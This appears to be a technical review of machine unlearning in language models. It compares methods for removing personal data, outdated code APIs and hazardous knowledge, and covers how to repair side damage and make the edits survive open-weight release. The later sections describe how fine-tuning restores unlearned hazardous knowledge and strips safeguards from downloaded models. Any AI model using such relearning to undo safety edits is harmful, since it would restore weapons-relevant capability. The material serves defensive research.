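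### Subtracting a task vector

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. To remove an ability, a developer first fine-tunes a copy of the model to be better at it. The developer then subtracts the change from the original weights:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

If fine-tuning moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry in the task vector is 0.03, and subtracting the vector with λ = 1 gives 0.47. To make a model less abusive, the developer would fine-tune a copy on abusive messages and subtract the resulting task vector from the original model's weights.

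Subtracting the task vector τ is closely related to gradient ascent. If the fine-tuning consists of a single step, τ equals −η∇loss, so subtracting it adds λη∇loss to the weights, which is one step of gradient ascent. Over many steps the two methods differ, because gradient ascent calculates each step on a model that is getting worse, whereas the task vector comes from ordinary training, which doesn't diverge. The developer can also try different values of λ without further training.

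The method assumes that if moving the weights in one direction adds an ability, moving them the opposite way removes it, which is plausible for small changes but less so for large ones. The vector also contains whatever else the copy learned from the fine-tuning text, including its vocabulary, format and grammar. Subtracting a vector made from 20 questions about the private individual could therefore damage the model's ability to answer questions about people in general. This makes task vectors better suited to removing a broad behaviour, for which there is plenty of varied text, than a few facts.

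### Locating and editing single facts

Researchers developed fact editing to correct mistakes in a model without retraining it. Qiu and colleagues distinguish it from unlearning by its goal, which is to make the model give a specified new answer. Unlearning removes information without necessarily replacing it.

ROME (rank-one model editing) is a well-known method. To locate a fact, the editor gives the model a prompt such as "The individual was born in" and records its activations. The editor then adds noise to the individual's name, so that the model no longer gives the right town, and restores the original activations one at a time. The activations that bring back the right answer when restored are the most likely to be involved in recalling the fact.

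ROME then treats a weight matrix W at that location as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, represents the individual, and multiplying it by W gives a vector v with the stored information. The editor finds a new vector v* that makes the model produce the desired answer, and changes the matrix to

W_new = W + (v* − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*, so the new information replaces the old. For a key that has little in common with k after adjustment by C⁻¹, the added part is close to zero, so the output hardly changes.

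To unlearn a fact, the editor could choose a v* that makes the model answer "unknown". Each edit handles only one statement, and an article about a person contains dozens. An edit that changes the answer to "Where was this person born?" may not change the answer to "Who was born in this town?", because the second question starts from a different key.

### How the methods compare under one set of tests

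Researchers usually test a new method on one benchmark with measures they choose themselves, so published results are hard to compare. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) puts nine methods, 16 measures and three benchmarks into one software framework. It also compares eight of the methods on TOFU, using a model with a billion parameters and 27 tuning trials per method.

Each method's overall score is the harmonic mean of its scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score uses membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. A method scores well if the attacker gets the same results as with a model that never trained on the forgotten authors. Very low confidence in the correct answer is as bad as high confidence, because it reveals that someone has altered what the model knows about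 the subject.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| "I don't know" with DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |
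| *Model never trained on the forgotten authors* | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

UNDIAL lowers the correct token's logit by a fixed amount and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible false answers it wrote itself.

The reason for the ranking is in the last row, where a model that never trained on the authors scores only 0.31 for forgetting, because it can guess some of the words in the answers. SimNPO scores almost the same, at 0.32, while gradient difference overshoots to 0.97. Dorna and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to stop unlearning once the model behaves as it would have if it had never trained on the data.

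When Dorna and colleagues left privacy out of the overall score, gradient difference moved from last place to first with 0.87, and AltPO came second with 0.76. That ranking suits a developer who only wants the information gone from the model's answers, but gradient difference still fails for someone who wants to conceal that the model ever had it. Tuning may also have affected the order, because Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, which could have favoured settings that forget too much. They didn't tune for privacy because the privacy scores require a retrained model that a real user wouldn't have.

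They also tested the measures by training 30 models on facts about the forgotten authors and 30 without them, then checking how well each measure told the two groups apart. A slightly modified version of the truth ratio did best. Given one model from each group, it ranked the pair correctly 95% of the time, compared with 79% for answer overlap. They then checked whether each measure's result still held after further training on the forgotten facts, and after storing the weights at lower precision. Extraction strength did best on all the tests combined. It is based on how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly.

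### Removing outdated code interfaces

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, reached a different ranking. They studied code-writing models that still use outdated APIs. "API" here means the functions that a code library offers to programmers, not access to a model over the internet. One outdated API is torch.norm in the PyTorch library, which PyTorch's developers have replaced with torch.linalg.norm.

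They started from 145 such replacements in eight Python libraries and collected real code that used the new functions. They gave each model the code up to the point where a new function appeared, sampled five continuations, and kept the cases where at least one continuation used the old function. They used half of these cases for unlearning and the other half for testing.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with 3 billion parameters. The first two columns show the percentage of continuations in the test half that contained the old or the new function. The third shows the percentage of problems the model solved on HumanEval, a general programming test.

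| Method | Old function | New function | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.90 | 19.95 | 51.83 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.95 | 4.04 | 42.68 |
| Gradient difference | 5.06 | 35.76 | 51.22 |
| NPO | 12.86 | 28.11 | 53.05 |
| SimNPO | 1.42 | 0.59 | 41.46 |
| Random labels | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| AdaLoRA-L (fact editing) | 0.66 | 86.20 | 4.26 |

Gradient ascent removed almost all uses of the old function but also most uses of the new one, which appears in similar code and often has a similar name. This side effect depended on the model. On DeepSeek-Coder, gradient ascent cut use of the old function from 30.34% to 4.36%, while use of the new one rose slightly, from 16.74% to 19.06%. On StarCoder2, it hardly affected use of the new function, but the old one still appeared in 11.15% of continuations.

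Liu and colleagues judge gradient difference the best compromise. It kept use of the old function to about 5% or less on all three models and did little harm to general programming ability, though it was not the most thorough method. SimNPO, which ranked first in OpenUnlearning, was among the most damaging.

Dorna and colleagues added training on retained examples to both SimNPO and NPO, while Liu and colleagues describe both methods as using only the forget set. Their gradient difference runs did train on retained examples, which were continuations the model itself wrote without the old function. Many of these probably used the new function, which would explain why its use rose. Liu and colleagues also took their settings from earlier papers instead of tuning each method, and didn't penalise a method for forgetting more than a retrained model would. Their result is therefore good evidence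 for gradient difference with well-chosen retained examples, but weaker evidence against SimNPO.

Editing on a large scale can harm a model's behavior beyond the intended change. AdaLoRA-L finds the layers most involved in using a function and trains only those layers to produce the replacement. Although this changed only a few of Qwen2.5-Coder's layers, the model then used the new function in 86% of continuations, including many where it had previously used another suitable function, and failed nearly all the HumanEval problems.

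Some functions were harder to remove than others. After gradient difference, Qwen2.5-Coder still used old functions from SciPy, a library for scientific computing, in 21% of continuations, compared with 2% for TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Functions that became outdated only after a model's training data ended were also harder to remove. On StarCoder2, they still appeared in 16% of continuations, compared with 3.5% for functions already outdated by then. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the earlier training data had presented these functions as correct, with little sign of a replacement. The comparison covers only three functions on StarCoder2 and seven on DeepSeek-Coder.

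### Choosing a method for the target

When the aim is to remove a personal record, the edited model should behave like one retrained without that record. Suppressing the record more than retraining would therefore counts as failure, and by this standard OpenUnlearning's results favour SimNPO with retained examples. Someone who downloads a model and has no retrained version for comparison could ask it similar questions about invented people, and stop training when it is about as unsure of the private individual as it is of the invented ones. A fluent false answer may match what a retrained model would say but could still harm a real person. Where that is a risk, training the model to answer "I don't know" may be the better choice.

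Shankar and colleagues regard influence-based methods as the most direct fit for personal data. These methods estimate how much each training example shaped the weights and then subtract that contribution. The estimate requires the original records and relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for large neural networks.

Copyrighted text is an easier target, because the usual complaint is that the model reproduces passages word for word. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression sufficient to address this under ordinary use. The forget set is the text itself, so gradient difference or NPO can work on it directly.

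RMU is the natural starting point for removing hazardous knowledge because it works from documents and doesn't need a list of forbidden answers. Shankar and colleagues demand true forgetting of such knowledge, but an RMU edit may be adequate as long as nobody outside the developer can retrain the weights. They also demand true forgetting of backdoors, which they rate as the hardest target for weight editing.

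Fact editing suits a small number of wrong or outdated facts that each have one correct replacement, such as the name of a company's chief executive. When many answers would be acceptable, as in code, gradient difference restricts the model's output less. Unlearning in general is poorly suited to falsehoods that the model has made up, because they don't come from any particular training example that a developer could put in the forget set.

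## Repairing the damage that weight edits cause

Editing a model's weights to remove some knowledge or ability usually damages others. Developers limit the damage by training on examples of what the model should keep, restoring lost abilities afterwards, changing fewer weights or stopping the edit sooner. Some of these methods also bring back what the edit removed, so evaluators need to check for that as well as measure the model's utility score.

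### Why forgetting spills over

The TOFU benchmark includes one invented author born in Tehran on 26 November 1972 and another born there on 22 September 1976. A model may have to forget the older author and remember the younger one, even though the questions about their full names are worded almost identically. Xie and colleagues warn that as the forget set grows, training may increasingly penalise the wording that the questions share instead of the facts about particular authors.

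The spillover is visible in the arithmetic of a single layer. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, use the fact that a linear layer multiplies its input activation x by a weight matrix W. One training step on a forget example changes the matrix by

ΔW = −η δ xᵀ,

where η is the step size and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a retain example with activation x′, the layer's output therefore moves by

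ΔW x′ = −η δ (xᵀx′).

The last factor measures how much the two activations overlap. If they are perpendicular, the factor is zero and the layer's output for the retain example doesn't change. If they have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the output for the retain example moves 90% as far as the output for the forget example.

When Xie and colleagues trained a small model on the forget examples, its loss on the retain examples also fell, even though they had removed from each update the directions that the retain examples used most. Unlearning moves the weights the opposite way along many of the same directions, so it can damage performance on the retain examples.

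### Adding a retain loss

The most common repair takes place during unlearning itself. The developer combines two losses, as in gradient difference:

total loss = forget loss + λ · retain loss.

The forget loss can be gradient ascent, NPO or another of the losses described earlier, and λ sets how strongly training protects the retain examples. One choice of retain loss is ordinary training on the retain set. Another is a KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which keeps the edited model's probabilities close to the original model's. At each position in the retain text, it adds up

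p₀(v) · log(p₀(v) / p(v))

over every token v in the vocabulary, where p₀ is the original model's probability and p the edited model's. The penalty is zero when the two models agree. If the original gave one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and the edited model gives each 0.5, the penalty is about 0.37.

A KL penalty doesn't require correct answers, so the developer can use any suitable text, but it preserves the original model's mistakes along with its knowledge. It also requires the original model's probabilities, which the developer must compute during training or store beforehand.

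Xie and colleagues measured both repairs in June 2026 by making Llama-2-7B-chat forget 10% of TOFU's authors. In the table, overlap and probability refer to the correct answers, and all scores are out of 100. The retrained model's scores are again the target.

| Method | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Probability, forgotten authors | Overlap, retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 75.37 | 91.85 | 78.40 | 91.37 |
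| Retrained without the authors | 73.12 | 39.90 | 32.78 | 87.66 |
| Gradient ascent | 9.77 | 29.98 | 45.25 | 28.47 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 54.11 | 41.27 | 69.30 | 46.30 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 45.66 | 37.04 | 70.65 | 37.17 |
| NPO | 48.32 | 28.94 | 44.68 | 29.07 |
| NPO + retain training | 55.93 | 35.59 | 37.71 | 35.01 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 54.15 | 34.44 | 35.91 | 33.40 |

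Gradient ascent's utility, a harmonic mean, is only 9.77 largely because the model gave the correct answers about retained authors an average probability of 1.36%. Without that score, the mean would be about 43.

Retain training raised utility to 54.11, but it also raised the probability of the forgotten answers from 45.25 to 69.30, most of the way back to the original 78.40. The overlap score of 41.27 doesn't reveal this because it is close to the retrained model's. The model had mostly stopped writing out the answers but still assigned them a high probability, which anyone who can see its token scores could discover.

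With NPO, retain training improved both utility and the match with the retrained model on the forgotten authors. But the repaired model's answers about retained authors scored only 35.01 for overlap with the correct answers, almost the same as its answers about forgotten authors. Zhang and colleagues got better results from combining NPO with retain training. Xie and colleagues ran the combination as a baseline for their own query router and used one learning rate for all the weight-editing methods, so more tuning might have improved its results.

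The same trade-off appeared on WMDP. NPO alone cut Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous questions from 50.95 to 31.22, but its MMLU score also fell, from 59.01 to 33.53. Adding retain training raised the MMLU score to 55.97 and the hazardous score to 42.39, which reversed more than half of the apparent forgetting. Some of that forgetting was probably not specific to hazardous knowledge, since a model that fails most academic questions will also fail most questions about viruses.

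### Repairing in a separate stage

A developer can also do the two kinds of training one after the other. In the impair stage, training on the forget loss alone damages the model's knowledge of the target, along with much else. In the repair stage, ordinary training on retain data restores the rest. The developer doesn't need a λ that works throughout, and can continue the repair until general abilities recover.

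The weakness of this approach is that the repair stage doesn't penalise the return of forgotten answers. The spillover formula applies here too, so a step that restores an answer about a retained author also changes the outputs for forgotten authors with similar activations. Belieni and colleagues warn that retain steps can restore forgotten content.

The risk is greater if the repair data contains some of the forgotten facts. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on 40 of the 400 TOFU questions they had been made to forget. The probability of the correct answers rose by 0.67 in a model unlearned with RMU and by 0.47 in one unlearned with NPO, compared with 0.05 in a model that had not previously trained on any of the 400. A developer should therefore check the repair data for the forgotten facts before using it and test forgetting again after the repair.

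### Limiting the edit to a small adapter

Another way to contain the damage is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has about 65,500. If the edit goes wrong, removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

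However, training fewer weights doesn't guarantee less damage. Hu and colleagues tested their unlearning method on TOFU with both full fine-tuning and a rank-16 adapter. The two versions forgot at a similar rate, but the adapter version's utility ended about 8 points lower.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *FIT to Forget*, point out that an adapter leaves the forgotten information in the base weights, where someone may be able to reactivate it. This is a bigger problem for a developer that publishes the base model and the adapter as separate files than for one that keeps the weights private, because anyone who downloads the files can leave the adapter out.

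Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, try to protect other abilities by applying the adapter in proportion to how closely a question resembles the forget data, as judged by a separate detector. In their tests of this system, called O³, accuracy on forgotten TOFU authors fell from 85.3% to 15.5% after three requests, while accuracy on retained authors fell from 85.8% to 84.9%. Belieni and colleagues found much weaker forgetting with a smaller model. Utility hardly changed over five requests, but the exact-memorisation score for the forgotten answers fell only from 0.97 to 0.84. They suspect the detector, because the unedited model answers any question the detector fails to flag.

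### Stopping early

A developer can also save a copy of the model every few steps and keep the one with the best balance between forgetting and utility. Utility can fall substantially as unlearning continues. When Xie and colleagues used NPO with retain training on TOFU, overlap on the retained authors fell from 57.17 at step 80 to 34.21 at step 200. With gradient ascent alone, overlap had reached zero for both forgotten and retained authors by step 140.

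*GUARD* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) selects checkpoints by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a retention score. A model that scores 0.95 for forgetting and 0.30 for retention gets about 0.46, while one that scores 0.70 on both gets 0.70. The retention questions should differ from the retain examples used in training, or the score may reflect memorised answers.

Stopping early limits how far the weights move but doesn't make the edit more selective, so it can't help if the model loses the knowledge it should keep before it loses the target knowledge.

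### Retain data for someone who has only the weights

All of these repairs are harder for someone who has downloaded the model, because they lack the original training data. Gao and colleagues note that even the developer may lose access to that data, for instance when a licence expires.

They tested how much retain data existing methods need. Their model received four requests in turn, to forget the biology, physics, chemistry and economics questions in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. The full retain set had about 5,000 questions from the rest of ScienceQA, and they repeated the experiment with smaller and smaller random samples of it. After the last request, they tested the model on new questions of the kind it was supposed to retain.

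Two methods, EUL and SOGD, began to degrade at 20%, or about 1,000 examples. EUL trains small added layers, and SOGD is a version of gradient difference that uses second-order information about the loss. At 5%, or about 250 examples, every method degraded markedly. How much a method degraded depended on its forget loss as well as on the data. On TOFU, cutting the retain set to a tenth reduced SOGD's accuracy on retained authors from 82.3% to 40.7%. The same cut reduced the accuracy of SOPO, which trains the model towards refusals, only from 80.2% to 80.0%.

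Gao and colleagues then kept the retain set at its full size but replaced a growing share of it with questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. When these made up 90% of the set, every method's accuracy on retained science questions had dropped sharply. About 500 science questions remained, and the 4,500 CommonsenseQA questions had done little to protect the model's knowledge of science.

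A downloader should therefore look for data close to the target. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes a substitute retain set that combines text on neighbouring subjects, such as harmless academic papers for WMDP, with general text such as Wikipedia articles. To remove the private individual from a model, a downloader might collect facts about other people from the same town and profession, and add general text to protect the model's other abilities.

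How well a substitute for the retain data works depends on the unlearning method. In one experiment in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), a similar dataset replaced the original retain data. The paper's own method lost less than 0.05 in accuracy on the retained questions, while most of the other methods lost around 0.15.

The model can also generate its own retain data. The downloader asks the original model ordinary questions and uses its answers with a KL penalty during unlearning. Yan and colleagues do this for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, so the retain data also includes the reasoning. Self-generated text matches the model's style and needs no human answers, but it protects only the subjects the questions cover. The downloader also has to remove any answers that mention the target,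 because the penalty would otherwise preserve them.

Hu and colleagues' method, SHRED, needs no retain set. It relies on harmless words such as "was born in" usually being easier for a model to predict than the name of the town that follows. SHRED ranks the tokens in each forget text by the probability the original model gave them, and by default treats the less likely half as the part to forget. At those positions, it sets the true token's target probability to zero and rescales the rest. If the original probabilities were 0.6 for the right town and 0.3 and 0.1 for two others, the new targets are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Elsewhere, the edited model learns to match the original. UNDIAL penalises the true token at every position, and the equivalent setting gave a worse trade-off in Hu and colleagues' tests.

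On TOFU, SHRED cut the average probability of forgotten answers to 0.055 with a utility of 0.637, compared with 0.294 and 0.557 for NPO with a retain set. General knowledge survived well, but knowledge close to the target was damaged. The probability of correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. On a benchmark of news articles, the score for retained news fell from 0.552 to 0.389, whereas a retrained model scored 0.550. SHRED is also a poor fit for WMDP, because it can't target a concept that never appears in the forget text. It is therefore a reasonable choice for a downloader who mainly wants to protect general ability, but data about neighbouring subjects still helps protect them.

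### Damage over repeated requests

Removal requests keep arriving after the first edit, and small losses compound. Ren and colleagues calculate that losing 3% of a model's remaining utility at each request would remove about 45% of the original utility after 20 requests, since 0.97²⁰ is about 0.54. They add that the loss per request is often much larger than 3%.

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, made the small model Phi-1.5 forget five groups of four TOFU authors in turn. With NPO and retain training, utility fell from 0.52 to 0.48 after the first group and to 0.18 after the fifth. This happened partly because each removal also weakens the model's memory of similar authors who are due to be removed later. A full-strength edit to remove those authors then suppresses answers the model has already partly forgotten,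 which causes more damage than the same removal would have caused in the original model.

Xu and colleagues describe a similar effect when requests overlap: each one makes the shared words less likely, until the model can hardly use them. Their method, FIT, skips a passage that closely resembles earlier requests, but only if leaving it out would barely change the loss. This check is needed because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look alike but concern different people. They tested FIT on up to 300 requests in a row, whereas Llama-3-8B had already declined sharply after 25 requests with gradient ascent.

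Belieni and colleagues use the spillover formula to protect earlier removals. After each request, their method, COP, stores the main directions of the forget examples' activations at each layer. For later requests, it replaces the gradient G with G(I − P), where P projects onto the stored directions. This update has no effect on any activation made up of those directions, so later retain training can't restore the forgotten answers through them. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B, which started with a utility of 0.599, after five requests to forget two authors each.

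| Forget loss, with retain training | Utility without COP | Utility with COP | Forgotten-answer overlap without COP | Forgotten-answer overlap with COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

COP may run out of room over a longer series of requests. Each one can reserve up to 256 directions per layer, so a layer with 2,048 inputs could be full after eight requests. Storing fewer directions leaves more room but weakens the protection. COP also doesn't fully protect against paraphrased questions, whose activations may lie outside the stored directions.

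Published results for these specialised methods don't always carry over to other models. Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, ALKN, kept utility at 0.45 after five unlearning requests on Phi-1.5. When Belieni and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.2-1B, utility fell to 0.004.

Handling requests in batches reduces the number of edits. *ICCU* (2026) assumes that developers will collect requests and process them in periodic rounds. Ren and colleagues mention a more thorough option, unlearning the whole accumulated forget set each time instead of adding one edit to another. The developer would have to keep the data that people had asked it to delete and use a method that can handle a large forget set. In Xie and colleagues' tests, model utility after gradient ascent was 64.45 when 1% of the authors were removed, 44.96 at 5% and 9.77 at 10%. With NPO and retain training, it was 60.92, 61.00 and 55.93,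 so this combination is much better suited to large batches.

### Signs that a repair has failed

The clearest sign of damage is broken text. After unlearning science questions, some models in Gao and colleagues' tests only repeated "answer" or "photo". When a model's answer overlap falls far below a retrained model's and its utility also falls, it has usually collapsed in this way.

Utility scores can miss damage that is confined to the forgotten subject. Hu and colleagues asked several unlearned models for the birth date of a forgotten TOFU author. The gradient-difference model repeated a Cyrillic token about 60 times, although its overall utility was 0.625, slightly above the retrained model's. The RMU model gave the correct date and then added that the information was fictitious. Reading a sample of answers reveals both problems.

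A utility score higher than the original model's is also a reason for caution. In Belieni and colleagues' tests on real people, SimNPO with COP raised utility from 0.497 to 0.720. They attribute such rises to the retain training, which used questions of the same kind as some in the utility test. A developer can check for this by testing the model on subjects absent from the retain set.

Reasoning models can also fail in their reasoning, before they reach an answer. Yan and colleagues found that a model trained to refuse could give a safe final answer but still reveal the protected fact in its reasoning. Other methods made the model repeat itself, leave its reasoning empty or omit the marker between reasoning and answer. Testers therefore need to read the reasoning as well as the answer.

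Researchers disagree about whether a model may invent answers after unlearning. Yan and colleagues count a made-up fact as a failure and prefer a fluent refusal, while Hu and colleagues count a plausible wrong birth date as a success because the retrained model also gives one. Hu and colleagues' standard fits the formal definition of unlearning, but Yan and colleagues' standard is safer for private individuals.

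## Preparing unlearned weights for public release

A developer that keeps its weights private can correct a poor unlearning edit later and, in the meantime, use filters around the model to block whatever the edit missed. Publishing the weights ends both options. Anything the developer wants removed must be gone from the weights at release and stay gone when other people train the model further.

### What release changes

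*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews the control a developer gives up by releasing a model's weights. Downloaders can switch off a filter supplied with the model, because it is a separate program. They can also fine-tune the model on any text they like, and people have already done this to thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot centrally monitor who uses the model or for what.

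A developer can't recall copies of weights it has released. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have replaced users' copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

An earlier release causes a similar problem. If a developer published a first version containing the private individual's details and unlearned them for the second, anyone who wants the details can keep using the first. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* that unlearning for privacy is meaningful only when the sensitive weights have stayed private and people reach the model through an API. If fine-tuning doesn't bring the details back, a developer preparing its first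 release is in a better position than this suggests, because no older copy is in circulation.

When a new version of the weights removes harmful knowledge, Thaker and colleagues expect businesses to have a reason to adopt it, since it protects their users and may limit their own liability. If they do, accidental harm falls, but someone who wants help with a weapon would choose the older weights.

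### Measuring how long unlearning lasts

The usual measure of durability is the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring the knowledge back. A tester sets a threshold, such as the loss of a model that never went through unlearning, then fine-tunes the unlearned model on text about the forgotten subject and notes when it reaches the threshold. If L is the loss on the forgotten material, ε the threshold and θₜ the weights after t steps of fine-tuning, then

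recovery time = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε.

A real attacker would look for the settings that work fastest, so careful testers try several learning rates and report the quickest recovery.

Step counts from different papers are hard to compare because the number of tokens per step varies. In one large test, described below, 10,000 steps covered about 305 million tokens, or roughly 30,000 per step. Other testers use much smaller batches, and some count examples or tokens instead of steps.

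Results also depend on who runs the test. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. Casper and colleagues estimate that when other researchers attack these defences, the best hold for only around several hundred steps. Their estimate covers safety training and unlearning applied to an existing model. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody knows whether suitable training text would be seriously hard to get. Since enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, they think the realistic aim is to make the attack sufficiently laborious.

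### Editing a finished model

Most of the weight edits described earlier do badly on this measure. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that Zephyr-7B answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly after unlearning with NPO, about the same as guessing. Fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised the score to 63%, nearly the 63.7% the model scored in the original WMDP experiments before any unlearning. With an extra "immunization" step, designed to slow later fine-tuning on the hazardous material, the score after the same fine-tuning was 36%.

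Fine-tuning on harmless text can undo unlearning. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on dangerous text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Fine-tuning the model on ordinary Wikipedia text rapidly removed the protection. A business that adapts a downloaded model to its own documents could therefore restore hazardous knowledge without meaning to.

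An experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why these edits are so fragile. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's token probabilities in both languages until the two models' probabilities were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle did. The same happened with models trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

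In much of the research on removing personal records, the standard is that an edited model should behave like a retrained one. This may be enough while the weights stay private, but it is a problem once they are public, because two models that give the same answers can differ greatly in how easily someone can restore the removed information.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to obstruct the relearning itself in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Fine-tuning hardly changes a weight whose gradient is near zero. Many language models contain gates, units that control how much of a signal passes through a layer. The gradient for a gate's weights includes, as a factor, the slope of the gate's activation function at its current input, u. For SiLU, a common activation function, the slope is 0.5 when u is 0 and about −0.0004 when u is −10.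 Pushing u far below zero therefore almost stops learning through that gate.

To find the right gates, the developer fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on some of the forbidden material and records which gates' inputs rise most. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains them to make those gates' inputs strongly negative on forbidden text. This training also suppresses forbidden answers and includes retain data.

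The protection can depend heavily on whether the defender prepared with the same data that the attacker uses. In one experiment, an attacker taught Qwen3.5-9B facts about 20 TOFU authors it had never encountered. Without a defence, the extraction score reached 91% after five passes through the data. It reached 45% when the defender had prepared with the attacker's questions, but 93% when the defender had used different questions about the same authors. Most of the smaller models kept a little protection when the questions differed.

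After 125 steps of attack, Zephyr-7B scored 34.1% on WMDP biology with gradient sealing, 34.8% with RMU and 36.4% with NPO. The low NPO score suggests the attack was mild, since 60 samples restored the same model to 63% in the immunization experiments. Li, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that on TOFU their model started with a lower score than its rivals and that the gap narrowed during the attack, so the comparison doesn't show that their model learns more slowly throughout.

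### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues included a student that started with random weights in their Korean experiment. Like the bilingual model, it was trained to copy the oracle, but it then learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. It had started with no knowledge of Korean and had received only the oracle's outputs.

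A developer who needs unlearning has no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. Its weights still held the suppressed ability, but little of that ability passed to the student. In some tests, the student resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. The student's resistance depended on the quality of the first edit. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a teacher that solved 62% of the retained problems and 6.8% of the forgotten ones, and its student was less resistant. An edit that made the model maximally uncertain about forgotten problems produced a better teacher, which solved 80% of the retained problems and 1.3% of the forgotten ones.

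Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N,

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a small random amount. The student then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of its performance on the retained material.

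A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. The developer also had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data as wanted or unwanted, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

Those results come from small models built for the experiment. On Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model, UNDO slowed the relearning of WMDP material but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off between the two. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining data.

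Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning the large model first adds little to the cost. Someone who has only the weights could also unlearn and then distil the model, using any broad collection of text, but this would take far more computing power than an ordinary edit.

### Filtering documents before pretraining

The most direct way to keep knowledge from ever entering the weights is to leave it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons.

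Their full filter has two stages. A keyword search keeps documents that contain fewer than two terms from a list, about 92% of the pretraining data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as hazardous, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. For the main part of pretraining, however, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged, 8.42% of the total. They accepted the loss of harmless documents to avoid missing dangerous ones.

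The researchers also had to fix WMDP's biology test, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model can do well without knowing any virology. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on subjects other than biology didn't fall.

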